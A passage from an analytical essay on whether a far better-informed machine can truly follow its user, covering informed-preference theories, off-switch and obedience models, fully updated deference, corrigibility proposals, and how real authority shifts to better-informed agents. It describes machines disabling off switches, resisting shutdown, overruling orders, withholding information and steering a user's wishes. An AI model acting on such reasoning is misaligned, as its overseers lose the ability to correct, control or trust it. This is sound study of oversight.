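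The objection associated with Velleman is that the same facts can be represented in many ways, and people may end up with different desires depending on which representation they see. A machine could tell the woman with the house how many people die each year without a hospice bed, or it could show her a film about one of them. Both might be accurate, and she might accept the charity's offer after the film but not after the figures. Telling her to consider the facts "vividly" doesn't settle which version she should consider.

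Railton saw part of this difficulty. In a footnote he argues that we can usually say how a small change in someone's beliefs would change their desires, and that enough small changes add up to full information. But this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the final result, which he admits is "a big 'if'". He also suggests that all of a person's beliefs together might determine their desires, at least once we have chosen a language to state the beliefs in. So the theory gives a single answer if neither the order of the changes nor the choice of language makes a difference.

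Sometimes every fair way of informing a user would lead to the same preference. Any honest description of dehydration would probably stop Lonnie believing that milk would settle his stomach. A machine could treat a preference as the user's informed preference if every fair way of informing them would lead to it, and otherwise accept that they have none. This answers the objection for Lonnie, but it leaves the woman without an answer.

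A deeper problem is whether anyone could have all the information at once. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in how each possible life would look to the person leading it. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, illustrates Rosati's doubt with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Normally only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

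Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also concludes that the approach is unworkable. Suppose the advisor has to learn what the lives are like by living them. If she lives them one after another and remembers each, she starts each later life with knowledge that a person who had lived only that life wouldn't have. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may judge them differently at different times, and we need a way to choose between her verdicts. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel says that full information removes limits that are fundamental in shaping our capacity to value things as we do.

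Norlin replies that Rosati shows the idea of an ideal advisor to be vexing, but not impossible. He also suggests that Rosati might accept the theory if "full information" meant all that a person is capable of knowing, instead of all there is to know. And someone choosing between two jobs can roughly compare two lives without having lived either. This seems right, but it doesn't help with options the user can't conceive, since they are by definition outside what she is capable of knowing. An all-knowing machine could consider both lives, but its preference between them wouldn't be hers.

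Rosati's other objection is that the advisor's wishes may have no authority over the person she advises. As Norlin puts it, someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants it. Similarly, a blunt woman may lack the empathy her advisor needs to understand how her remarks hurt her friends, and so she may not care what such an empathetic advisor wants for her.

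Railton can deal with the pie, because his advisor has to say what he would want in the actual person's position, which includes hating chocolate. The empathy is harder to deal with, but Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her, so the advice does appeal to something the blunt woman cares about if she wishes she were kinder. Yudkowsky similarly asks what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were. Neither approach helps if the woman is content to be blunt.

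Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that my informed self can't want me to want something that it would be irrational for me to want, so I must have some rational way to acquire the desire. What my informed self could reasonably want me to want therefore depends on what it could reliably convey to me. Lonnie-Plus could convey his advice in one sentence, but the Council can convey nothing about relativity to an ant. On Shemmer's view, then, an informed ant couldn't reasonably want an actual ant to want the trip.

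All of these objections are weakest where the user lacks a fact or two that the machine could simply supply, and would agree at once on hearing them. They grow stronger as the informed person differs more from the actual one. Informed preferences are therefore least reliable where the machine couldn't have told the user what they were missing, which is where the Council needs them.

### When a wish covers the new option and when it doesn't

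A user's existing wishes may settle what to do about an option he can't conceive. They may also have no bearing on the option, or they may extend to it in several ways that are equally faithful to him.

The hunter-gatherer Fred doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is. Yudkowsky points out that he still wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that fills the solar system with paperclips, presumably because he and everyone he loves would die. The ants' wishes apply to the antifungal for a similar reason. They also apply to the anteater farms, since ants who understood the farms would rather have no humans around. In cases like these, the user can't conceive of the whole option but has a settled view about something it would do to him.

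A machine that acts on such a wish is following its user, even though he can't understand what it is doing, because it would have acted differently if he had wanted something else. The same test distinguished between the two nurses and between the two shoppers. The machine is conforming to his wish rather than obeying him, since he never gave an order about the matter. He may be unable to check any of this, which affects how far he should trust the machine but not whether it is following him.

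Sometimes the user's wishes don't apply to the new option. Conitzer mentions people who care about what happens to ghosts, which is difficult for an AI that knows there are no ghosts. Near-light-speed travel may be similar for ants. If they want food, safety and a thriving colony, and the trip affects none of these, nothing they want counts for or against it. The Council might instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but Conitzer says this would owe more to the Council's own view of what is good for ants than to anything the ants want. I think he is right, and this would be true even if the Council's view were correct.

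Unlike an ant, a person can have wishes about things she can't conceive, because she can describe them in general terms. She can want the machine to leave alone whatever she couldn't understand, or to use its own judgement. A machine that did as she wished would be following her in a real but limited sense. A waiter follows a customer in the same way when he is told to bring whatever is good today and chooses the dish himself. She might instead want the machine to do whatever she would want if she understood. The machine would then have her permission to extrapolate, but it couldn't find the answer by extrapolating if there were no fact about what she would want.

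Finally, there may be more than one answer to what a user would want if she knew more. Railton allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, and he doesn't think this is a problem. If Lonnie-Plus doesn't mind whether Lonnie drinks water or weak tea, a machine can bring either and still be following Lonnie's wishes. The case is harder when the informed versions of a user disagree, as the woman's might about the hospice, depending on what the machine told her first. If she would stand by her answer either way, each informed version of her would think the other had made a mistake.

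If the machine picks one of these versions and sells the house accordingly, it has made the choice itself. It can truthfully say that a well-informed version of her would approve, but it could have said the same about the opposite choice. It still follows her when it rejects whatever every version of her would reject, such as the bidder who plans to demolish the house. Among the remaining options, it can follow her only by leaving the matter open until she decides. Yudkowsky similarly recommends that an AI acting for humanity as a whole keep options open when it can't predict what people will decide. If spread and muddle are too great, he says, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

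Leaving the matter open works for the woman because she can come to understand the offer, but it doesn't work for the ants, who will never be able to decide about the spaceship. If the Council waits for them to decide, they will stay on Earth forever because of its choice to wait.

### How far ahead the machine is

Conitzer doesn't claim that his seven memoirs cover every possible arrangement, and says he would be glad to hear of one that avoids all the problems. He assumes that people's brains stay roughly as they are and don't merge with machines. He allows that some of the arrangements might not be so bad. Perhaps people could settle for safety without everything else the universe has to offer, provided they admitted what they were giving up.

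Conitzer also suspects that many alignment researchers have a more modest machine in mind, even when they talk about superintelligence. It might be smarter than people in every field, but by a margin that a talented person could nearly close in a lifetime of study, so users could still usefully weigh in on its decisions. He doubts that the gap would stay so small. He sees a sign of the limits of human understanding in quantum physics, which people are little closer to grasping intuitively after a century. But a gap in understanding matters less when users can still judge what an option would do to them. Patients who know nothing about nuclear spin, for example, have firm views on whether to have an MRI scan.

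Conitzer finds it more realistic that a dangerous machine might be far better than people only at some things, such as engineering, or might imitate people very quickly but with little understanding. Another machine might be able to build a superintelligence without being one, though it would probably know as little as we do about how things look to a superintelligence. None of these machines is as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, and work on aligning them may be valuable even if it wouldn't carry over to a machine that is that far beyond us.

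In his last candidate, the machine is the one that cannot conceive of something its users know. A machine might understand the physical world far better than people do and still not know what it is like to be a person, just as a colour scientist who had spent her life in a black-and-white room wouldn't know what it is like to see red. It would need something from its users that it couldn't work out for itself. If there are facts of that kind, the machine wouldn't be all-knowing in the sense used here, however much physics it knew.

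Conitzer suggests that aligning a machine as far beyond us as we are beyond ants may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. He borrows the term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it would let you solve all the others in the class. He doesn't conclude that alignment is hopeless, since computer scientists often find decent approximate solutions to such problems after giving up on fast exact ones.

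Moral realists believe that there are moral facts. If they are right, a superintelligent machine would be more likely than we are to discover those facts, and Conitzer thinks we might then feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. If they are wrong, the machine has no independent standard to use where we have no wishes to guide it, and unintended results will be harder to avoid. But Conitzer also asks whether we would accept it if the right thing turned out to be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. A machine that did this might be acting morally, but it would be going against the wishes of nearly everyone it was supposed to obey.

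## When knowing more removes the reason to defer

A machine that isn't sure what its user wants has a good reason to ask her before it acts, because it might learn from her answer. The reason weakens as the machine finds out more about her, and a machine that already knew everything she wanted would have nothing to learn by asking. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this situation, which let us calculate how much a machine gains by deferring, meaning leaving the user a decision it could have made itself.

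### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would let people switch it off. A machine with any fixed goal has a reason to prevent this. As co-author Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The paper proposes giving the machine the goal of getting a person what she values, while leaving it unsure what that is.

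The game has two players, a human and a robot, and the robot moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can tell her its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off. Or it can switch itself off.

Suppose the machine selling the late father's house can accept an offer that expires tonight. The sale is worth 10 to the woman if she would want it and −8 if she wouldn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. The machine assigns probability p to her wanting it. If it accepts without asking, the expected value is 10p − 8(1 − p), or 18p − 8. If it asks her, and she says yes exactly when she would want the sale, she gets 10 in those cases and 0 otherwise, so the expected value is 10p.

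Accepting without asking beats doing nothing only if p is above 4/9. Above that point, waiting gains 8(1 − p) over accepting, which is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that she would have stopped it. Below it, the machine's best alternative is to do nothing, and waiting gains 10p over that.

| Probability that she wants the sale | Accept at once | Ask and wait | Gain over the best alternative |
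|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the machine believes. Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. But the gain shrinks as the machine becomes more confident, and disappears when it is certain. A machine that knows she wants the sale has no preference between asking her and going ahead.

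The result depends on her answer being connected to what she wants. If lightning were as likely to shut the machine off during a good sale as a bad one, the machine would gain nothing by exposing itself to it. The off switch is different because the human presses it when the action is bad for her.

It takes very little to tip a confident machine into not asking. The game assumes that asking is free, but if a late phone call cost the woman 0.1, a machine that was 99% sure would not make it. The game's main theorem also assumes that she never gets the answer wrong. Suppose she does so with probability e, whichever answer is right. Waiting then beats accepting at once only if

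8(1 − p)(1 − e) > 10pe

The left side is what she saves by stopping bad sales, and the right side is what she loses by stopping good ones. A machine that thinks the sale is a toss-up will wait unless she errs more than 44% of the time. At p = 0.9 it will wait only if she errs less than about 8% of the time, and at p = 0.99 less than about 0.8%. A machine that is certain won't wait if there is any chance that she will turn down a sale she wants.

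Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine is sometimes right not to defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on her own. The car knows it should drive there safely, and the toddler has little idea when to stop it, so it would be irresponsible to give her an off switch.

They also give a general formula for a machine whose belief about the value of the action, U, follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

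Gain from waiting = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better for her. C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how well her choices track her interests. The second is what the machine would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. As the machine's uncertainty falls, the first term shrinks and the second can outweigh it.

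A designer might try to preserve deference by keeping the machine unsure what its user wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the machine gets a noisy reading of a customer's preferences. Making the machine more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss in usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from. A machine that has no idea what its user might want can't tell which plan to propose.

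Even a machine that knows exactly what the woman values may have reason to defer to her, because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote, she may know some fact about the world that it doesn't. If she has heard that the buyer is about to go bankrupt, the machine should listen when she says no. An all-knowing machine would already know about the bankruptcy, so it wouldn't have this reason to defer.

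### Learning first and deferring never

In the basic game, the machine can find out what the human wants only by waiting for her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. With another source of information, the machine might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. If the woman keeps a diary that settles whether she would want the sale, a machine that starts at p = 0.5 can expect 5 whether it asks her or locks her out and reads the diary. If she sometimes answers wrongly and the diary is never wrong, the machine does better by locking her out and reading it.

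The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the machine has learned everything it can from people, it no longer has a reason to defer to them. It can also predict this in advance, so it has a reason to protect itself now.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem using an imagined machine with three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The machine now knows that the blue theory is probably wrong, but it can't tell which of the other two is right. Russell's side argues that it should let the programmer switch it off, because people will then pursue what they really want, which will probably serve the machine's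 goal better than a guess would. MIRI replies that the machine would do better to resist, keep studying people until it has settled the question, and then make red paperclips forever.

No amount of evidence can correct the machine in this story, because the truth isn't among its three theories. Russell objected that nobody should build such a machine. He said a sensible one would start with a very wide range of theories, rule none of them out, and act cautiously and ask permission while it was still learning. He added that if it ended up very slightly wrong, people would probably still be far better off than without it. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would leave the machine's best guess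 far from what people value.

Astral Codex Ten declined to judge between Russell and Yudkowsky, but said the main question was whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of people that they can't correct. The answer determines how much harm the machine would do, but not whether it would defer. Russell himself says that a machine that is already certain what the human will decide has no preference between asking and acting. Yudkowsky says that even a perfect learning rule would produce a machine that did what people wanted and still wouldn't let them switch it off. On either account, a machine that has finished learning has no positive reason to defer. Its user may never notice this if its model of people is right, but she can do nothing about it if the model is wrong.

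### Robots that overrule mistaken orders

The off switch gives the human only a veto. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) let her give orders. In each round she tells the robot which of several actions to take, and the robot can take that action or a different one. She knows how much weight she gives to each feature of an action, such as its price or speed, but the robot can only estimate these weights from her orders so far.

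Milli and colleagues define two quantities. The robot's obedience is the probability that its action matches the human's order. Its autonomy advantage is the extra value she can expect from what the robot does, compared with what she ordered:

Autonomy advantage = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

"Obedience" here means only that the robot's action matches the human's order, whatever the robot's reasons. When the action matches, the human gets the same result as if the robot had simply followed the order, so the robot can improve on her orders only if it sometimes disobeys.

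According to the main theorem, the best possible robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is rational, meaning that she always orders the action that is best for her. If she is rational, each order rules out every set of weights on which some other action would have been better. Her latest order is then best on all the remaining sets, so the robot can't improve on it. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will eventually learn her weights well enough to recognise those mistakes, and in the long run it will follow an order only when the action is best for her.

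Milli and colleagues simulated this with ten actions and ten features in each round, and a human who chose better actions more often than worse ones. Over time, the robot's advantage rose and its obedience fell. The more mistakes the human made, the more she eventually gained from the robot's independence. But she also had to wait longer for it, because her orders were poorer evidence of what she wanted.

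All of this assumes that the robot has the right model of the human, so Milli and colleagues also tested robots with wrong models. When a robot was wrong about how often the human makes mistakes, the effect depended on how it estimated her weights. A robot that chose the weights that made her past orders most likely behaved exactly as it would have with the right error rate. The wrong error rate did change the behavior of the theoretically optimal robot, which averages over all possible weights.

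Mistakes about which features she cares about are more serious. Suppose the machine selling the house has three offers. One is the highest and quickest, one is the lowest and slowest, and one is in the middle on both. The woman tells it to take the middle offer because that buyer won't sell on to a developer. If the machine's model includes only price and speed, no weighting of the two makes the middle offer the best. The machine therefore treats her order as a slip and won't follow it, even if it is the first order she has given. In the simulations, robots with features missing from their models obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse for the human than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots with irrelevant extra features in their models made the safer mistake of obeying more than they needed to, and still did better than a blindly obedient robot.

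Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, ten orders in their test, and checks how often its estimation method would have led it to follow a human's first order. A robot whose model has the right features would nearly always have followed it. If the robot often wouldn't have, it concludes that its model is faulty and goes on obeying. This worked in the simulation, and MIRI's paperclip machine lacks a check of this sort. But the check detects only gaps that make orders look inexplicable. If the buyer who won't resell to a developer had also made the highest offer, the seller's order would have fitted the machine's model perfectly, and the check would not have revealed the gap.

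### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The human in these models knows what is good for her, even if she sometimes makes mistakes. But a user who knows far less than the machine can reason perfectly and still be wrong, because she hasn't seen what the machine has seen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) adds this possibility to the model. The human and the machine still share a goal, and the human is perfectly rational, but each sees only part of the situation.

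Their main example is about deleting files. A user's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has some code that will delete the files, and only the machine knows whether the code is of the legacy type, which works on version 1.0, or the modern type, which works on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

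| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the machine always asks before it runs anything. The user should say no on version 1.0, where her possible payoffs of +3 and −5 average −1, and yes on version 2.0, where her possible payoffs of −1 and +5 average +2. The code then runs only on version 2.0, and the average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

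They can do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user gives the same answers as before, but now the legacy code also runs on version 1.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal arrangement, so a machine that has exactly the same goals as its user will sometimes act without asking her, even if she is perfectly rational. Legacy code does only slight harm on the wrong system, but modern code could crash her computer, and only she knows whether it would.

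They also prove that if the human's observations add nothing to the machine's, some optimal arrangement has the machine never waiting for her, and if the machine's observations add nothing to the human's, some optimal arrangement has it always waiting. This requires only that one of them know whatever the other does, not that either know everything. A user's observations can't add anything to those of an all-knowing machine, so the machine can make every decision itself without any loss to her. It could also ask her and get the same result if she always said yes, so the theorem gives no reason either to ask her or to avoid asking.

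Garber and colleagues found that a machine can have reason to defer less when its user knows more. In another version of the game there are three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. Type A is worth +1, −2 and +3 on the three systems, and type B is worth −5, +3 and +3. If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the machine should ask about both types, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the machine should run type A without asking and ask only about type B, and the average rises to 4/3.

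This happens because she learns something from the machine's question. Now that she can distinguish 1.0 from 1.1, she can use type B everywhere except on the one system it would crash, but only if she knows the code is type B. The machine can't tell her this in words, so it lets her know by asking only when the code is type B. If it kept asking about both, the average would be 7/6, which is better than before but worse than 4/3.

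Communication between the machine and its user fully solves the problem only if at least one of them can tell the other everything it has seen. If the machine can do this, there is an optimal arrangement in which it always defers, because the user then knows whatever it knows. If it still can't report everything, allowing it one more message can change it from always deferring to almost never deferring. A machine that knows vastly more than its user probably can't report everything, like the humans who couldn't explain infection to Conitzer's ants.

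Garber and colleagues built their examples to show that these effects are possible, and they don't know how often such cases occur in practice. They also ask why anyone should mind if the machine bypasses its user only when this serves her best. One of their answers is that a model's payoffs may leave out some of what she cares about, so a machine that maximises them may not do what she would prefer overall.

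### Uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference

The philosopher Sven Neth offers two reasons why even an uncertain machine might not defer. The first, from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), is that the machine might not value learning. The argument for waiting resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. But Good's theorem applies only to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. Designers might prefer a machine that pays special attention to the worst case, and such a machine can rationally avoid information because it might be misleading. Updating correctly is also too hard to compute in many realistic problems, and a sophisticated machine would know that it might make mistakes.

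This reason concerns machines that still have something to learn. Neth's second reason, that the user's signals may mislead, applies more strongly the more the machine knows. He adapts an example of Russell's in which a machine called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so there is a 90% chance that she would like the hotel, and booking it without asking has an expected value of 40. If her answer is always right, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because Rob then books only if she would like the hotel, and the average value in those cases is 45.

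Now suppose Rob gets the wrong answer from Alice with probability ε, since she might be lying or deceiving herself, or he might mishear her. The value of asking and then doing as she says falls to 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob does better to book without asking if ε is more than about 1.2%. Neth argues that even if Alice is more reliable than that, for any error rate above zero, Rob will stop deferring if he is confident enough.

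Rob still has no objection to hearing what Alice thinks. Neth distinguishes between deferring to someone, which means doing what she says, and learning what she says before deciding. At an error rate of 2%, if Alice says no, the probability that she would like the hotel drops from 90% to about 16%. But she would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose only 5 if she didn't, so the expected value of booking is still positive, at about 2.8. Rob therefore books the hotel even though he thinks she probably wouldn't like it.

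Given Rob's beliefs, this is the best thing he can do for Alice. Neth worries about where those beliefs come from. Whether Rob defers depends on the beliefs about Alice that he starts with. These are presumably just as hard for a designer to get right as a specification of what people want, and the Off-Switch Game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from having to write one in advance. Mistaken beliefs could also lead to something much worse than an unwanted hotel room. Neth borrows another example from Russell, in which a machine fights climate change with a method that turns the sky permanently orange. The machine may go ahead without waiting for people's answer if it is confident enough that they would approve.

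### Orders as evidence

In all of these models, the machine treats an order only as evidence of what the user wants, so it defers less as its knowledge grows and eventually stops. Hart's account of obeying requires treating an order as a reason in its own right, which none of these models does.

An all-knowing machine of the kind in these models always conforms to the woman's wishes without ever obeying her. Suppose she wants tonight's sale, but she is tired, misreads the machine's message and says no. The machine will sell the house, just as it would have if she had said yes. If she doesn't want the sale, it won't sell, whatever she says. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about a machine that perfectly pursues what people want, which AI researchers sometimes call a sovereign. Such a machine follows commands only in the sense that it treats them as evidence of what people want, so a polite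 request would work just as well.

The user can't tell a machine that knows everything and aims at what she wants from one that is equally confident but wrong. Either one will overrule her and sincerely tell her that it is giving her what she wants. If she has the first machine, she might have little to complain about. Her order would be most useful to her when the machine is wrong, but the mistaken machine is just as ready to discount it.

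She may also want to make the decision herself. The Off-Switch Game leaves out this preference, because the sale is worth the same to her whether she approves it or the machine proceeds without asking. Suppose instead that being asked is worth an extra 0.5 to her. At p = 1, asking is then worth 10.5 and not asking is worth 10, so even an all-knowing machine will ask, as long as she answers correctly. An assistant aligned in Christiano's sense would also ask, since being asked is one of the things H might want.

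This gives the all-knowing machine a reason to defer that doesn't depend on ignorance. But the machine weighs that reason against everything else she wants. If there is more than a 5% chance that she will mistakenly turn down a sale worth 10, the expected loss exceeds 0.5, and the machine will stop asking. Her orders would be final only if she wanted even her mistaken orders obeyed, and wanted this more than anything she might lose by it. Few people want that for every decision, and the machine would still judge how much she wanted it.

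### Making deference an aim in itself

Some researchers therefore want deference to be one of the machine's aims, so that it doesn't depend on the machine's estimate of what the user wants. They call a machine corrigible if it is disposed to let people correct it, redirect it or switch it off. A few go further and argue that corrigibility should be its only aim. On their view, even a machine that knew what its user wanted deep down shouldn't pursue it until she told it to.

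The argument for a single aim is that a machine with two would have to trade them off. If it aimed both to remain correctable and to sell houses, any time or money it spent on selling could have gone into making itself easier to check, and somebody would have to decide how to weigh the two. Other researchers think of corrigibility as a limit that designers can place on a machine with any goal. The machine could then pursue house sales as hard as it could, provided it stopped when its user told it to.

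An obvious drawback of the single aim is that a purely corrigible machine wouldn't care about the woman or anyone else. If warning her that a buyer plans to demolish the house helped her direct the machine, it would warn her, but not out of concern for her or the house. It would also carry out cruel orders as faithfully as kind ones, so whether it did good or harm would depend on who gave them.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a January 2026 workshop paper, follows the second approach. It starts from five conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible machine should shut down when asked, shouldn't prevent people from asking, and shouldn't try to get itself shut down. Any machines it builds should be corrigible too, and it should otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. Nayebi rewards the machine separately for five things, in order of priority: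 deferring, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights differ so much that no success at the task can make up for a failure to defer.

A simplified version with only two of these rewards shows how this works. Suppose the machine selling the house gets whatever the sale is worth to the woman, plus 11 points if it asks her or minus 11 if it does anything else. Not asking could gain it at most 10 points from the sale, when she would have mistakenly turned down a sale she wanted. So it asks even if it is certain she wants the sale, and however often she makes mistakes. Nayebi proves that a machine with all five rewards always waits when it can. This holds even in Garber and colleagues' version of the game, where giving the user more information could make an ordinary machine wait less. If the machine learns its rewards imperfectly,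 the chance that it fails to defer, lies or does something irreversible stays below a limit proportional to the size of the errors.

This machine passes the test that the others failed. If the woman says yes, it sells, and if she says no by mistake, it doesn't, although she wants the same thing in both cases and it knows what that is. It gets its reward for waiting no matter what she answers, which is close to Hart's idea that an order counts regardless of its content.

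This loses her the autonomy advantage that Milli and colleagues measured. If each good sale is worth 10 and she mistakenly turns down one in five, she loses 2 on average every time the machine asks her about one. Nayebi proves that being corrigible and benefiting the user are logically independent, so a machine can satisfy the conditions for deference and still leave her worse off than if she had never switched it on. With the five rewards he proposes, she can expect not to lose overall, provided that shutting the machine down is safe and she always does so when her evidence suggests that its plan is worse than doing nothing. The second condition is demanding for someone who knows far less than the machine.

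*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to change how a machine with almost any goal scores its options, so that it accepts being stopped or given a new goal. The method doesn't require the machine to already aim at what its user wants. Hudson points out that the Off-Switch Game does assume this, though nobody yet knows how to guarantee it.

Suppose a machine has a plan worth 10 by its own standards, and it knows that its user will tell it to stop. It could ignore her and get 10, unplug its off switch and get 9 (losing 1 for the unplugging), or stop when told to and get nothing. Ignoring her is the best option, and if it couldn't ignore her, it would unplug the switch. Hudson lets the machine reject a stop request without penalty, and scores each option by what it would have achieved if the machine had rejected the request, even if it accepts. Stopping on request then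 scores 10, the same as ignoring her. A small bonus for accepting requests, say 0.5, breaks the tie. The machine chooses the plan and stops when she tells it to, which scores 10.5, while unplugging the switch scores at most 9.5.

The machine can stop even when it knows that she is making a mistake and knows exactly what will be lost by stopping. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the transformed machine performs as well as the original until someone asks it to change, and he reports that machines learned such goals in two experiments in simple grid worlds. One weakness is that the scoring doesn't penalise the machine for blocking a stop request when it loses nothing by doing so, so designers have to make sure that interfering with the switch always leaves it worse off.

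Hudson's machine obeys a narrower range of orders than a good servant would, since the method covers only requests to stop or change its goal that come through a channel its designers have approved. The method also doesn't ensure that the user knows when to make such a request, so a machine could accept every order to stop while leaving her unaware that she should give one. Hudson says that keeping her informed would have to be part of the original goal.

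## How control can pass to the better-informed party

A machine could carry out every order its user gives and still run her affairs, as Wiener suspected the learned Greek slave ran his Roman master's. This could happen if she depends on the machine for everything she knows about her options. It could also happen if the machine influences what she wants, so that she sincerely orders what it has led her to want.

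### Approving whatever the machine proposes

The sociologist Max Weber described a political master facing trained officials as a dilettante facing experts. He also noted that officials can have substantial control over a bureaucracy even though they own none of its resources. The economists Aghion and Tirole turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A country's president, for example, has real authority over only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

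In the model, a principal has to choose among several projects, and an agent investigates them for her. The projects all look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one is so bad that a principal who knows nothing would rather do nothing than pick at random. Her favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth b to him. If they go ahead with his favourite, she can expect αB, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his favourite suits her. If they go ahead with hers, he can expect βb. She finds out what every project is worth with probability E, and he does so with probability e. If she has formal authority, their expected payoffs are:

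Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her investigation

Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − the cost of his investigation

If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only he is informed, he recommends his favourite, and she accepts because αB is better than nothing. If she gives him formal authority instead, he picks his favourite whenever he is informed and takes her suggestion only when he isn't:

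Principal: eαB + (1 − e)EB − the cost of her investigation

Agent: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − the cost of his investigation

Suppose the machine has read every offer for the father's house and the woman has read none, so e = 1 and E = 0. The best offer is worth 10 to her. The machine's favourite has a 0.8 probability of being that offer and is otherwise worth nothing to her. If she keeps the right to decide, she approves what the machine recommends and can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8. She can expect the same if she signs that right away, and the machine gets its favourite in either case. One time in five she approves an offer that is worth nothing to her, but she can't tell when this is happening, and rejecting every recommendation would leave her with 0.

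With E and e held fixed, the difference between her two payoffs is Ee(1 − α)B, which is what the right to decide is worth to her. In this example, it equals 2E. The right is worth nothing if she knows only what the machine tells her, 0.2 if she has a 10% chance of finding out about the offers herself, and 1 if she has a 50% chance.

If α were 1, she would get the best offer every time. But she would have approved a worse one just as readily, so her approval still wouldn't control the outcome. This is the argument missing from Wiener's example. A slave who cared only about his master's wishes would still run the household if his master knew only what the slave told him.

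A better machine also gives its user less reason to investigate for herself. Being informed gets her B instead of the eαB she can expect otherwise, a gain of (1 − αe)B. In the house sale, that gain is 6 if the machine has only an even chance of being informed, and 2 if it is always informed. If it is always informed and its favourite suits her 99% of the time, the gain falls to 0.1, and reading the offers would not be worth an afternoon. Aghion and Tirole find that principals also approve more without checking when they have many subordinates or little time. Someone supervising many fast machines would have both problems.

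The agent may also prefer to keep the principal uninformed. A small rise in E changes his payoff in proportion to (β − e)b. If he knows everything (e = 1) and β is 0.8, this is −0.2b. He loses when she learns more because she becomes more likely to overrule him. An agent with formal authority loses nothing by telling her. A user who keeps the right to decide may therefore give a machine with slightly different aims a reason to tell her less.

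Her right to decide can still be useful when she is uninformed. Aghion and Tirole add in a footnote that if one of the projects the agent might recommend would harm the principal, she can refuse to approve anything until he proves that his proposal isn't that one. The woman, for example, could demand a binding promise from the buyer not to demolish the house. This works only if she can check the evidence herself, and Conitzer's ants could hardly check evidence about a spaceship.

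Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving up formal authority is that an agent works harder to get information if nobody can overrule him. An all-knowing machine doesn't need that incentive, so its user has less reason than a manager to give up the right to decide.

### The valet and the billionaire

A user who reads every document herself can still lose control if the machine affects what she wants. *The limits of corrigibility* (Stuart Armstrong, 2018) illustrates this with an ageing billionaire who wants to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family albums to help him decide. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could sway him by putting flattering photographs of one grandnephew on top. A better valet would bring a representative selection, or ask what criteria the billionaire meant to use and choose photographs relevant to them.

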